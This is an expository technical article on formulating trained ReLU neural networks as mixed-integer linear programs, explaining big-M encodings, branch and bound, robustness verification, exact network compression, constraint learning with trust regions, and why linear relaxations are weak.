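# Optimising over trained ReLU networks: mixed-integer programming, relaxations, heuristics and the limits of scale in verification

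## How a trained ReLU network becomes a mixed-integer program

Optimising over a trained neural network means keeping its weights fixed and searching for an input that maximises or minimises its output, or makes the output meet some condition. An engineer may want the plant settings for which a network predicts the highest yield. A safety analyst may want to know whether any slight change to a photograph of a stop sign would make a classifier label it as a different sign.

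For networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, this question can be written exactly as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. Operations researchers have studied MILPs for decades. Given enough time, commercial solvers such as Gurobi and CPLEX can find the best solution and prove that no better one exists. The time needed depends heavily on the network, and most of the research on the subject tries to reduce it.

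Training holds a network's inputs fixed and changes its parameters, whereas optimising over a trained network holds the parameters fixed and changes the inputs (Fang and Serra, 2026, *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*). Fixing the parameters makes the problem linear. A neuron multiplies its weights by the numbers it receives. During training, both factors are unknown from the second layer on, and a linear program cannot contain a product of two unknowns. Once the weights are constants, the product is a linear term. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, gave these products of unknowns as the reason their model does not suit training. They also doubted that provably optimal weights would be worth having, since such weights tend to overfit the training examples. A search for the worst possible input to a given network,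 by contrast, aims to exploit every peculiarity of that network.

### Neurons, activation patterns and linear regions

A ReLU neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. The result is the pre-activation:

g = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The neuron then outputs y = max(0, g). It is active when g is positive and inactive when g is negative. In a feedforward network, the first layer of neurons takes the input, and each later layer takes the outputs of the layer before it. The last layer usually has no ReLU, because a ReLU there would prevent the network from outputting negative numbers.

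The kink at zero makes a ReLU network piecewise linear; without it, the stacked layers would reduce to a single linear function. The activation pattern of an input is the list of neurons that are active for it. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) defines a linear region as the set of inputs that share a pattern. (Some earlier papers define it as a largest connected set on which the network is linear, which differs only in degenerate cases where neighbouring patterns produce the same function.) Within a region, each neuron either passes on its pre-activation unchanged or outputs zero, so the whole network reduces to one function Tx + t. The matrix T is the product of the weight matrices after the rows belonging to inactive neurons are set to zero.

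Each region is a polyhedron, a set with flat faces, because "this neuron is active" becomes a linear inequality on the input once the states of the earlier neurons are known. Many patterns never occur. In an example from *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023), the boundaries of three neurons in a single layer are three lines in a two-dimensional input space. Three lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces, so at least one of the eight conceivable patterns is impossible. With more layers the regions become less regular, because the boundary of a later neuron bends wherever it crosses the boundary of an earlier one. Serra and colleagues give an example with two inputs and three layers of two neurons each, which has 64 conceivable patterns but only 20 regions.

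For a network that small, one could solve a separate linear program on each region and keep the best answer. But the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, so listing them all is infeasible for most networks of practical interest. The MILP avoids the list by encoding the activation pattern in binary variables, whose values the solver chooses as part of the optimisation.

### The encoding of one neuron

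Suppose that over all allowed inputs the pre-activation g never falls below l and never rises above u, with l negative and u positive. These two numbers are the neuron's activation bounds; the simplest way to get them is to propagate the range of the input through the layers. Add a binary variable z, meant to equal 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not. Four inequalities then describe the neuron:

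- y ≥ g
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ g − l(1 − z)
- y ≤ uz

It is worth checking both values of z.

If z = 1, the third inequality becomes y ≤ g, which together with the first forces y = g. The fourth becomes y ≤ u, which is true anyway. Because y must also be at least 0, g must be at least 0, so z can be 1 only for inputs that activate the neuron.

If z = 0, the fourth inequality becomes y ≤ 0, which together with the second forces y = 0. The first then requires g ≤ 0, and the third reduces to g ≥ l, which holds by the definition of l. When g = 0, z can be 0 or 1, and y = 0 either way.

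The third and fourth inequalities are big-M constraints, which are linear constraints that a binary variable switches on or off using a large constant, here −l or u. If these constants are too small, the constraints exclude valid inputs and the program no longer describes the network. Overly large constants leave the program correct but cause numerical trouble and slow the search. A neuron whose lower bound is at least 0 is always active, so y = g, and one whose upper bound is at most 0 always outputs zero. Both kinds are called stable, and only unstable neurons need the binary variable z.

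A small example, from Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, will be useful several times. The neuron is y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), and both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The pre-activation runs from −1.5 at the corner (0, 0) to 0.5 at the corner (1, 1), so l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, and the encoding becomes:

- y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 1.5
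- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 + 1.5(1 − z)
- y ≤ 0.5z

At (1, 1) the pre-activation is 0.5. Setting z = 1 gives the correct output, y = 0.5, while z = 0 is infeasible because it would require y ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0.5. At (1, 0) the pre-activation is −0.5, so z = 0 gives y = 0, and z = 1 is infeasible because it would require y ≤ −0.5 and y ≥ 0. The neuron is active in a small triangle at the corner (1, 1) and inactive in the rest of the square, which gives two linear regions.

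Several papers, including those by Serra and colleagues and by Fischetti and Jo, write the same constraints by splitting the pre-activation g into a positive part y and a negative part s, with g = y − s and both parts nonnegative. This equation alone does not determine y, because adding the same amount to both parts still satisfies it. The binary variable z determines y by forcing one of the two parts to zero. Substituting s = y − g recovers the four inequalities above. Many solvers also accept the rule in logical form, "if z = 0 then y ≤ 0", and compute the constants themselves. Fischetti and Jo use the opposite convention for z, so in their notation z = 1 means that the neuron is inactive.

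### From one neuron to the network

Encoding a whole network means writing these constraints for every hidden neuron. Each hidden neuron's y appears in the weighted sums that define g in the next layer, and the output layer has only the weighted sum. The input is also constrained, for instance so that every pixel lies between 0 and 1. The objective can be any linear function of the variables, such as one output minus another.

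The formulation is exact. Serra and colleagues prove that, if the constants are large enough, fixing the input forces the program's output to equal the network's. Fixing all the binary variables instead selects a single activation pattern and leaves a linear program over the corresponding region, which may be empty.

The program also stays compact, with at most one binary variable and a few inequalities per neuron. One of Fischetti and Jo's classifiers of handwritten digits takes 784 pixels as input and has three hidden layers of eight neurons each, so its hidden neurons need 24 binary variables. A classifier with two hidden layers of 500 neurons each, still small for machine learning, needs up to 1,000. These programs are harder to solve than the number of variables suggests, partly because each weighted sum involves every neuron of the previous layer, and solvers work best when each constraint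 contains few variables.

### Relaxation, branching and the two bounds

Solvers can handle very large linear programs quickly, but binary variables make a MILP hard. A solver therefore begins with the linear relaxation, in which each z may take any value between 0 and 1. The relaxation allows every true solution along with many false ones, so its maximum is at least the true maximum.

At the input (1, 0), the example neuron's true output is 0, but the relaxation also allows the false solution y = 0.25 with z = 0.5. At that z, the third inequality requires y ≤ −0.5 + 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the fourth requires y ≤ 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The relaxation is loose because the big-M constraints depend on the inputs only through their weighted sum.

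Suppose the neuron's output is a profit, x₂ costs 0.4 per unit, and the task is to maximise y − 0.4x₂ over the square. The relaxation reaches its maximum of 0.25 at the false point just described. This value is a dual bound, meaning that no input can exceed it. Running the input (1, 0) through the neuron gives y = 0 and a profit of 0. This is a feasible solution, an actual input with its true output, so the true maximum lies between 0 and 0.25.

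Branch and bound narrows this interval by splitting the problem on a binary variable, here z. With z = 0, the output is 0 and the best possible profit is 0. This is no better than the solution already found, so the solver discards the branch. With z = 1, the output is x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 and the best profit is 0.1, at (1, 1). This point is a true solution because z is a whole number. The lower bound rises to 0.1 and the dual bound falls to 0.1, so the solution is optimal.

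For a real network, the solver repeats these steps many times. It solves the relaxation of a subproblem and, if some z is fractional, picks one and creates two smaller subproblems, one with that z fixed at 0 and the other with it fixed at 1. It drops any subproblem that has no solution or whose dual bound is no better than the best feasible solution so far. The largest dual bound among the subproblems still open is the dual bound for the whole problem. With N binary variables, the solver may have to examine as many as 2ᴺ complete assignments, and maximising the output of a ReLU network is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network. In practice, dropping subproblems early keeps the search manageable, but this works only if the dual bounds are tight.

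When time runs out before the two bounds meet, the solver reports the gap between them. Fischetti and Jo used CPLEX to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a digit classifier choose a particular wrong digit, with a limit of 300 seconds per run. For a network with 70 hidden neurons and no special effort to tighten the activation bounds, the solver proved optimality in 7 of 100 runs, and the average remaining gap was 71.8 per cent. With a gap that large, the best solution found may be poor, or it may already be optimal but not yet proved so.

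The relative importance of the two bounds depends on the use. Someone choosing plant settings may be content with a good feasible solution. Verification often maximises the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one over all small changes to an image. A feasible solution with a positive value shows that the network can be fooled. Proving that it cannot be fooled requires a dual bound below zero, which failed attempts to fool it cannot provide, however many there are. Anderson and colleagues give this as the main reason to prefer mixed-integer programming to heuristic search for such problems.

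### Any input is a feasible solution

Deciding whether a MILP has a feasible solution is NP-complete in general, but Fischetti and Jo observed that finding one is easy when the network is the whole model. Any input within its limits, even a random one, gives a feasible solution, because a single forward pass, the ordinary layer-by-layer calculation of the network's output, sets every remaining variable. Choosing the binary variables at random usually fails, because no input produces the resulting activation pattern.

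They therefore recommended finding good inputs with a fast method such as gradient ascent, then letting the solver improve them. Without this help, a general-purpose solver may not find even a feasible solution, although one forward pass through the network provides one. Tong, Cai and Serra (2024), in *Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks*, ran Gurobi for an hour on networks with random weights, and it found no feasible solution for those that were both wide and deep.

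The advantage shrinks when further constraints involve the network's output. If a network predicts how much of a resource a plan consumes and the plan must stay under a cap, a random plan may well exceed it. In their experiments on fooling a classifier, Fischetti and Jo required the score of the chosen wrong digit to exceed every other score by at least 20 per cent, so the original, correctly classified image was not a feasible solution.

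### Origins of the encoding

Big-M constraints had long been a textbook device when several groups applied them to neural networks within months of one another, for different reasons. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, wanted to know how large a disturbance a classifier tolerates before its confidence in its answer drops. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, checked image classifiers against small perturbations, including networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, most of which were stable. Serra and colleagues used the encoding to count linear regions. Fischetti and Jo used it to find images that maximise a chosen neuron's activation, and to find adversarial images. They learned of the region-counting paper late and did not claim that the model was new.

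The early versions differ in how they bound each neuron, which affects how tight the relaxation is. Cheng and colleagues used one constant per neuron for both directions, while Tjeng and colleagues kept l and u separate. In the example neuron, a single constant would have to be 1.5, the larger of the two magnitudes. The relaxation would then allow an output of 0.5 at the input (1, 0), twice the error of the version with separate bounds.

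Packages such as JANOS, OMLT, PySCIPOpt-ML and Gurobi Machine Learning generate the constraints from a trained network, so few users now write them by hand.

### Which layers fit

The encoding works for any piecewise-linear layer. A convolutional layer, the standard component of image classifiers, applies one small set of weights to many patches of an image. In the program, each application becomes a separate neuron with mostly zero weights, so a network with few parameters can still produce a very large program. Average pooling and the shortcut connections of residual networks are linear, so they need no binary variables. Neither does batch normalisation, which only rescales numbers by constants once training has ended.

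Max pooling, which outputs the largest of several numbers x₁ to xₙ, needs one binary variable per candidate, exactly one of which equals 1. The output y must be at least as large as every candidate and no larger than the one whose variable is 1. Tjeng and colleagues first remove any candidate whose upper bound lies below the lower bound of another. Mixed-integer constraints can also encode the leaky ReLU, which has a small slope in place of the flat part, and maxout, which takes the largest of several weighted sums.

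Smooth activation functions do not fit this formulation. Cheng and colleagues included one, the arctangent, by replacing it with a quadratic approximation, but this led to a harder class of problem and inexact results. The GELU and the SiLU, smooth functions similar to the ReLU that are common in large generative models, raise the same difficulty.

Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. When it is the final layer of a classifier, one can drop it and compare the scores directly, because the largest score always receives the largest probability. Probability ratios can also be checked from the scores. Cheng and colleagues show that one class is at least α times as probable as another exactly when its score is higher by at least ln α. These shortcuts don't work inside a network, where later layers use the probabilities themselves. The attention layers of transformers, the architecture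 of current language models, use softmax this way, so the exact encoding does not extend to them.

Fang and Serra regard this as a minor loss for optimisation with learned constraints, where the modeller can train a modest ReLU network for the purpose. That seems right for their setting. A verifier usually has less choice, because they have to check the network that somebody intends to deploy.

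## Verification, compression and learned constraints: what each use asks of the solver

Verification starts from a trained classifier and an image x̂ that it labels correctly. Let c be the right label and w a wrong one, and let s_c(x) and s_w(x) be the network's scores for these labels on an input x. The adversarial problem is then:

maximise s_w(x) − s_c(x) over all inputs x within distance Δ of x̂

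Linear constraints can limit the distance under two common measures: no pixel may change by more than Δ, or the absolute changes of all the pixels may add up to at most Δ. A classifier of the ten digits has nine wrong labels for each image, so proving it robust around an image requires showing that nine such maxima are negative, while finding a positive value for any of the nine disproves robustness.

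### Why failed attacks prove nothing

Suppose the image shows a 7 and w is the label 1. On the original image the 7 scores 6 and the 1 scores 2, so the objective is 2 − 6 = −4. A heuristic search raises it to −0.8 and then stalls. This shows only that the maximum is at least −0.8. The network could still be robust, or the maximum could be +0.2, in which case it is not. If the search finds an input where the objective is +0.2, that proves the network is not robust, and anyone can confirm it by running the input through the network and seeing the wrong label.

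Branch and bound supplies the missing upper bound. Its dual bound might start at 9 and fall to 1.5 after an hour, which is still too high to rule out a misclassification. Once it reaches −0.1, no allowed input can make the network score the 1 above the 7. Verification needs only the sign of the maximum, so the solver can stop there, even though the true value may lie anywhere between −0.8 and −0.1.

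A network with one input and three neurons shows how a search can miss a counterexample. Let x lie between 0 and 1, and let the score difference be

−0.8 + 1000 × [ReLU(x − 0.500) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.501) + ReLU(x − 0.502)]

This function equals −0.8 everywhere except on a spike between 0.500 and 0.502, where it rises to +0.2 and falls back. It is positive only between 0.5008 and 0.5012. A thousand random inputs all miss that interval about two-thirds of the time, and gradient ascent from a point outside the spike does not move because the slope there is zero. Solving the MILP, which has three binary variables, finds the spike immediately. Trained networks seldom have this structure, but a heuristic's failure to find a positive value does not rule out such a spike, and a search over an image's hundreds of inputs can miss a small region.

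Heuristics are still useful to a verifier because they can find counterexamples that an exact solver misses within its time limit. Tong and colleagues tested a classifier with two hidden layers of 500 neurons on 50 images of handwritten digits, allowing pixel changes that added up to at most 5. For five images, their heuristic found a counterexample within an hour and Gurobi did not. Repeating such tests over many images, and proving that no counterexample exists where the solver can, gives bounds on a classifier's accuracy under attack.

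### Proving that a neuron is stable

Exact compression aims to produce a smaller network that computes the same function. It also depends on dual bounds, but uses them to prove statements about single neurons. Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, define two networks as locally equivalent if they give the same output for every input in a chosen domain, such as all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Equivalent networks have the same accuracy on any test drawn from that domain, so the smaller one needs no retraining. Ordinary pruning changes the function, so it does not guarantee the same accuracy, and its errors can fall more heavily on some classes than on others.

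The method looks for stable neurons by maximising and minimising each neuron's pre-activation over the whole domain, using only the part of the network that feeds into it. A maximum of at most 0 or a minimum of at least 0 proves the neuron stable. The neuron from the earlier example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), is unstable on the unit square because its pre-activation ranges from −1.5 to 0.5. It would be stable with a bias of −2.5, which lowers the maximum to −0.5 and keeps the neuron off, or with a bias of 0.5, which raises the minimum to 0.5 and keeps it on.

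Simple arithmetic is enough in the first layer when each input has its own range. From the second layer on, the values reaching a neuron depend on one another through the earlier layers, and the exact answer requires the MILP. Here too the solver can usually stop early, because a negative dual bound on the maximum pre-activation proves that a neuron is always inactive, and one input with a positive pre-activation shows that it is not.

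### Removing neurons without changing the output

An inactive neuron outputs 0 for every input in the domain, so deleting it and its weights does not change the next layer's sums for those inputs.

Active neurons need more care because their outputs vary. Since the ReLU never clips them, however, each output is simply a weighted sum plus a bias, and some of these sums may be redundant. Suppose three neurons that are always active compute:

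- h₁ = x₁ + 0.2
- h₂ = x₂ + 0.1
- h₃ = 2x₁ + x₂ + 0.9

Substituting the first two into the third gives h₃ = 2h₁ + h₂ + 0.4. If a neuron in the next layer has a weight of 3 for h₃, that weight can be removed by adding 6 to the neuron's weight for h₁, 3 to its weight for h₂ and 1.2 to its bias. Once the corresponding change has been made to every neuron in the next layer, the third neuron can be removed. This merging works whenever the weights of one always-active neuron are a linear combination of the weights of other always-active neurons in its layer.

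If every remaining neuron in a layer is always active, the layer is linear and can be merged with the next one. A layer that computes W₁h + b₁, followed by a layer with weights W₂ and bias b₂, becomes a single layer with weights W₂W₁ and bias W₂b₁ + b₂. Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam expected this to happen in practice only on very small domains.

Each of these steps replaces an expression with an equal one, so the output is unchanged wherever the proofs of stability hold. Outside that domain, a deleted neuron might have switched on, so the original and compressed networks can differ.

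Their program, LEO, compressed classifiers of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of 25, 50 or 100 neurons each. Much depended on ℓ₁ regularisation, a penalty during training on the absolute size of the weights. It can leave a neuron's weights so small relative to its bias that no input changes the sign of the pre-activation. The averages for the largest networks, which have 200 hidden neurons, were as follows, with 31 networks in each row:

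| Strength of ℓ₁ penalty | Accuracy | Always inactive | Always active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.00% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 98.14% | 29.7 | 29.1 |
| 0.0005 | 97.14% | 61.6 | 93.4 |

LEO removed all the inactive neurons, which made up 15 and 31 per cent of the total in the two regularised groups. Networks trained without a penalty had nothing to remove. LEO merged no active neurons, probably because each has at least 100 incoming weights, and a few dozen weight vectors of that length are rarely linearly dependent. The mild penalty gave a smaller network and slightly better accuracy, whereas the stronger one lowered accuracy by about a percentage point.

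### One program for all the neurons

Solving separate MILPs for each neuron is slow. LEO took about 28 seconds on networks with 50 hidden neurons and roughly 15 times as long on those with 200. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) speeds this up by using the fact that stability is easier to refute than to prove. Two inputs, one that activates a neuron and one that does not, are enough to show that the neuron is unstable, and a single input can provide such evidence about many neurons at once.

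The ISA algorithm first runs the training images through the network and records whether each neuron is ever active and ever inactive. Any neuron seen in both states is unstable and needs no further work. For the others, ISA solves a MILP to find an input that produces as many unseen states as possible. A neuron never seen active gets a variable p ≤ z, where z is its usual binary variable, and a neuron never seen inactive gets a variable q ≤ 1 − z. The objective is to maximise the sum of the p and q variables. Each time the solver finds an input with a positive objective value, ISA removes the newly observed states from the objective. Once the solver proves that the maximum is 0, no allowed input can produce any of the remaining states, so the neurons with those states are stable.

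A steady supply of inputs helps, and they are easy to find because any input gives a feasible solution. ISA takes the input from each relaxed solution the solver computes and runs it through the network. The relaxed solution's other values may not match what the network computes, but its input tends to lie in a promising direction.

ISA's median speed-up over LEO was 183 times on classifiers of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. On MNIST, the speed-up grew with the network, from 77 times for two layers of 100 neurons to 193 times for two layers of 400. ISA could handle networks with five layers of 100 neurons or two layers of 800. The experiments stopped near that size because most MNIST runs then took more than three hours. ISA removed about 20 per cent of the neurons and 40 per cent of the connections from the larger MNIST networks that matched the accuracy of unregularised networks.

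The training images alone suggest that 32 per cent of the MNIST neurons are stable. Few of those neurons changed state on the test images, and by that measure compression based on this estimate would have removed only about 1.2 per cent too many. The estimate takes seconds and may well be good enough for somebody who just wants a smaller classifier. Establishing that the two networks are equivalent requires a proof, because neither image set covers the domain.

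Exact compression also finds removable connections that magnitude pruning misses. This common rule deletes the smallest weights first, but a neuron that never switches on can have large weights. At the same pruning rate, magnitude pruning would have kept on average 18 per cent of the connections that ISA removed.

*Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) shrinks a network before verification. It deletes the inactive neurons and rebuilds the active ones as a smaller set whose pre-activations are never negative, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged. *Linearity-based neural network compression* (2025) folds individual linear neurons into the next layer, which must then receive the removed neurons' inputs directly. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) gives up exactness to remove more neurons. It treats a neuron as almost stable if, for example,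 it is in the same state for at least 99 per cent of sampled inputs.

### Networks as constraints and objectives

In verification and compression, the network itself is the object of study, whereas constraint learning uses a network to represent something else, usually as one part of a larger optimisation model. Fang and Serra distinguish two reasons for doing this. The relationship may have no known formula, only data, or it may have a formula that is too awkward for the solver, in which case the modeller evaluates it many times to create training data. For example, when power-grid operators decide which plants to run, a network can replace the nonlinear equations for the flow of alternating current.

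Food aid is an example of the first kind. The World Food Programme has to choose how much of each food goes into a basket. The basket's nutrient content is a weighted sum of the quantities, but there is no formula for how palatable people will find it. Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021) learn that relationship from data on how well people like different baskets in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*. They then embed the trained model in the optimisation and require predicted palatability to reach a chosen level. They use the same approach to design chemotherapy regimens under a learned limit on toxicity.

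Zhu and Burer (2024), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, describe another application, by Bergman and colleagues, in which a university divides a fixed scholarship budget among applicants. A model estimates each applicant's probability of accepting a place from their school record and the scholarship offered. The university chooses the scholarships to maximise the expected size of the incoming class. If the model is a neural network, the MILP needs a copy of it for every applicant whose scholarship is undecided, so even a small network can produce a large program.

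### Optimisation bias

Verification searches for a network's errors, whereas in constraint learning those errors distort the optimisation. Suppose three plans would each earn a profit of 10, but a network predicts profits of 8, 10 and 12. Its errors average zero, yet the optimiser selects the third plan, with a predicted profit of 12. Fang and Serra use the term optimisation bias for this difference between the predicted and true values of the chosen solution. In maximisation problems the bias is typically positive, as in their advertising experiment, because the optimiser is more likely to select a plan if the network overestimates its value.

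A large search space worsens this problem because it includes inputs unlike any in the training data, where the network's errors may be huge. In *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization*, Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict critics' scores for wine from its chemical properties, then searched for the properties with the highest predicted score. The resulting wine combined high acidity with high pH, although more acidic wines in the data have a lower pH, as chemistry requires.

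Better solvers cannot cure this. Proving that a wine is optimal shows only that no other input has a higher predicted score.

### Keeping the optimiser near the data

The usual remedy is to add a constraint, called a trust region or validity domain, that keeps the input close to the training data. The simplest version limits each input to its observed range. This would not have prevented the impossible wine if high acidity and high pH each occurred somewhere in the data. The convex hull is stricter, since it admits only weighted averages of the data points. Its constraints are linear, but they need one extra variable per data point. The hull can also be too strict, because with a hundred or more inputs, even real new observations almost never fall inside the hull of the old ones. Maragno and colleagues therefore allow solutions a chosen distance outside it.

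Shi and colleagues proposed using an isolation forest, a collection of decision trees that split the data at random values. An unusual point tends to end up alone after a few splits. Their constraint requires the solution to lie deeper than a set number of splits in every tree, and a MILP can express this requirement with binary variables.

They compared seven variants on 210 problems, built from seven mathematical functions with known minima. They sampled noisy data from each function, trained three kinds of predictive model, and minimised the predictions. The isolation forest closed 73 per cent of the gap between the function's true value at the unrestricted solution and its true minimum, and the convex hull closed 44 per cent.

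In Shi and colleagues' neural network experiments, the unrestricted optimum had a worse true value, on average, than the best point in the training data for six of the seven functions. When the isolation forest restricted the search, the optimum was better than that point for five of the seven. The data were centred on the true minimum, which somewhat favours trust regions. But when Shi and colleagues removed the data nearest the minimum, unrestricted optimisation did worse than the best data point on all seven functions, and optimisation with the isolation forest did better on six. The networks were also small and not very accurate.

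Zhu and Burer extend the convex hull to outcomes as well as inputs. The chosen input, together with its predicted outcome, must be a weighted average of observed pairs of inputs and outcomes. Their illustration minimises (x − 1.75)² for x between 0 and 4, with data at 1, 1.75, 2.25 and 3. The predictive model is a straight line fitted to those four points, y = 0.5x − 0.41, which is a poor fit but easy to follow:

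| Restriction | Chosen x | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond 0 ≤ x ≤ 4 | 0 | −0.41 | 3.06 |
| Convex hull of the inputs | 1 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| Extended convex hull | 1.375 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The line slopes upwards, so the unrestricted optimiser chooses the left edge. The ordinary hull limits it to the leftmost data point. The extended hull excludes even that point, because the prediction there, 0.09, is far below the observed outcome of 0.56.

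In 37,800 experiments, about a third of them with neural networks, the extended hull gave a smaller prediction error at the chosen solution than the ordinary hull more than 60 per cent of the time. But safer solutions can be further from the optimum. In a test that set prices for two products, the extended hull cut the median violation of the true demand limit to about a tenth of the level with simple ranges, but its prices were about 17 times as far from the true optimum.

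A case study on avocado prices shows how much the choice can matter, although its demand model used boosted decision trees rather than a neural network. With only a $2.00 cap on prices, the optimiser predicted a national profit of $45.84 million for one off-peak week and set the price at the cap in seven of eight regions. In the data, the average price was $1.14 and average revenue in an off-peak week was $31.10 million. With the extended hull, the predicted profit fell to $32.54 million, which is more believable but can't be checked because there is no ground truth.

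As another safeguard, Maragno and colleagues require a learned constraint to hold for several models trained on different samples of the data, which multiplies the size of the program. If the true function can be evaluated again, an engineer can also test the optimiser's choice, add the result to the data and retrain. As *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026) points out, this is impossible when the dataset is fixed, and the method then has to rely more on a trust region.

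### What each use can do without

The size of the domain affects how hard the MILP is to solve. Verification searches a small neighbourhood of one image, where many neurons are stable, but it must repeat the search for every image, on a network that may be very large. Compression runs once per network but covers every possible input, so its activation bounds are wider. Even a modest restriction on the inputs helps. The average runtime fell by 18 per cent when Serra, Kumar and colleagues limited the total brightness of MNIST images to the range seen in the data. In constraint learning, the domain is the range of decisions under consideration, and the modeller can narrow it with a trust region and choose a smaller network.

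The three uses also differ in how useful an unfinished run is. In verification, a dual bound still above zero does not settle whether the property holds, however close to zero it is. Compression can tolerate some failures, because a neuron without a proof can stay in the network. Failures are easier to tolerate when each neuron has its own program, as in LEO. If ISA stops before its dual bound falls below 1, it has identified many unstable neurons but has not proved any of the others stable.

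Constraint learning needs a proof least. If a network's predictions are typically off by 5 per cent, there is little point in spending hours closing a 1 per cent gap between the best solution and the dual bound. A good feasible solution inside a sensible trust region is usually enough, so heuristics are well suited to this use. The modeller can still use the dual bound to judge whether further search could improve the predicted result by much, but no bound on the network can guarantee that the real plan will stay within its budget or toxicity limit.

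## Why the linear relaxation is weak

The linear relaxation provides the dual bounds for branch and bound, and for ReLU networks these bounds are often far above the true maximum. Part of the error comes from individual neurons, because the big-M constraints relate a neuron's output only to its pre-activation and not to the inputs that produced it. The rest comes from relaxing each neuron separately, even when several neurons depend on the same inputs.

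### The triangle relaxation

Removing the binary variable z shows how much slack one neuron has. For a given pre-activation g, the big-M constraints limit the output to y ≤ g − l(1 − z) and y ≤ uz. Raising z tightens the first limit and loosens the second, so the output can be largest where the two meet, at z = (g − l)/(u − l). This gives

y ≤ u(g − l)/(u − l)

Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ g, this inequality describes a triangle in the (g, y) plane with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Two of its sides form the graph of the ReLU, and the third joins the ends of the graph. No smaller convex set contains the graph, so this triangle relaxation is the best possible when only l and u are known. Its error is largest at g = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows y to be as large as u|l|/(u + |l|). If the bounds are −r and r, the largest error is r/2.

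### Error within one neuron

For the earlier example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) on the unit square, the upper side of the triangle becomes y ≤ 0.25(x₁ + x₂). The relaxation can be tightened because the inputs themselves lie in the square. The tightest relaxation is the convex hull of the neuron's graph, which contains only weighted averages of true input-output pairs.

| Input | Pre-activation | True output | Largest output in the hull | Largest output in the big-M relaxation |
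|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0.5, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The inputs in the first two rows have the same pre-activation, so the big-M relaxation allows an output of 0.25 at both. Every convex relaxation must allow that output at (0.5, 0.5), because this input is halfway between (0, 0), where the output is 0, and (1, 1), where it is 0.5. But (1, 0) is a corner of the square, so it is not an average of other allowed inputs, and the hull contains only the true output there.

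Anderson and colleagues show that this error can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a neuron with no bias sums η inputs, where η is even and each input lies between −γ and γ. If half the inputs are γ and the other half are −γ, the true output is 0. This input is a corner of the domain, so the hull allows only that output. The big-M relaxation allows outputs up to γη/2, because the activation bounds are −γη and γη. With 100 inputs between −1 and 1, the error is 50. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the big-M formulation can be especially weak near the boundary of the input domain, which is also where linear programs tend to have their optima.

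The maximum of two numbers, which max pooling uses, has the same problem. A network can compute it as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the maximum never exceeds 1. But at (1, 1) the pre-activation x₁ − x₂ is 0 and its bounds are −1 and 1, so the triangle relaxation allows the neuron to output 0.5, for a total of 1.5. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) use this example in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* and cite a theorem by Baader and colleagues that no ReLU network computing the maximum of two inputs gets exact bounds from the triangle relaxation.

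Extra inequalities that involve the individual inputs, such as y ≤ 0.5x₂ in the first example, can remove the error within a neuron.

### Error between neurons

A network that uses two neurons to compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), for x between −r and r, always outputs 0. Each neuron has only one input, so its triangle is already the convex hull of its graph, and no inequality for a single neuron can tighten the relaxation.

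At x = 0, each triangle allows any output from 0 to r/2. Nothing in the program requires the two neurons to have equal outputs, so the relaxation can set the first to r/2 and the second to 0, for a difference of r/2. A joint relaxation of both neurons would contain only points where their outputs are equal, and its bounds would be exact.

Trained networks rarely contain identical neurons, but neurons in the same layer share their inputs, so their pre-activations tend to be correlated. The linear relaxation preserves part of this correlation because each pre-activation is still an exact weighted sum. However, it does not link the errors in the neurons' outputs, so it can place each output on whichever side of its triangle most helps the objective.

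### How the error grows with depth

If we multiply the difference by 4 and feed it to a second pair of identical neurons, the true input to that pair is always 0, but the relaxation allows anything between −2r and 2r. If we use these values as the activation bounds, the relaxation allows the second pair to produce a difference of r. Multiplying by 4 again gives bounds of −4r and 4r for a third pair, which can then produce a difference of 2r. The error doubles with each layer, and after ten pairs the relaxation allows an output of 256r for a network that always outputs 0.

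Every neuron in this chain has the tightest relaxation that its activation bounds permit, but those bounds are loose because they include the error from earlier layers. Exact bounds would stop the growth immediately, since the first difference is always 0, and even moderately tighter bounds would limit it.

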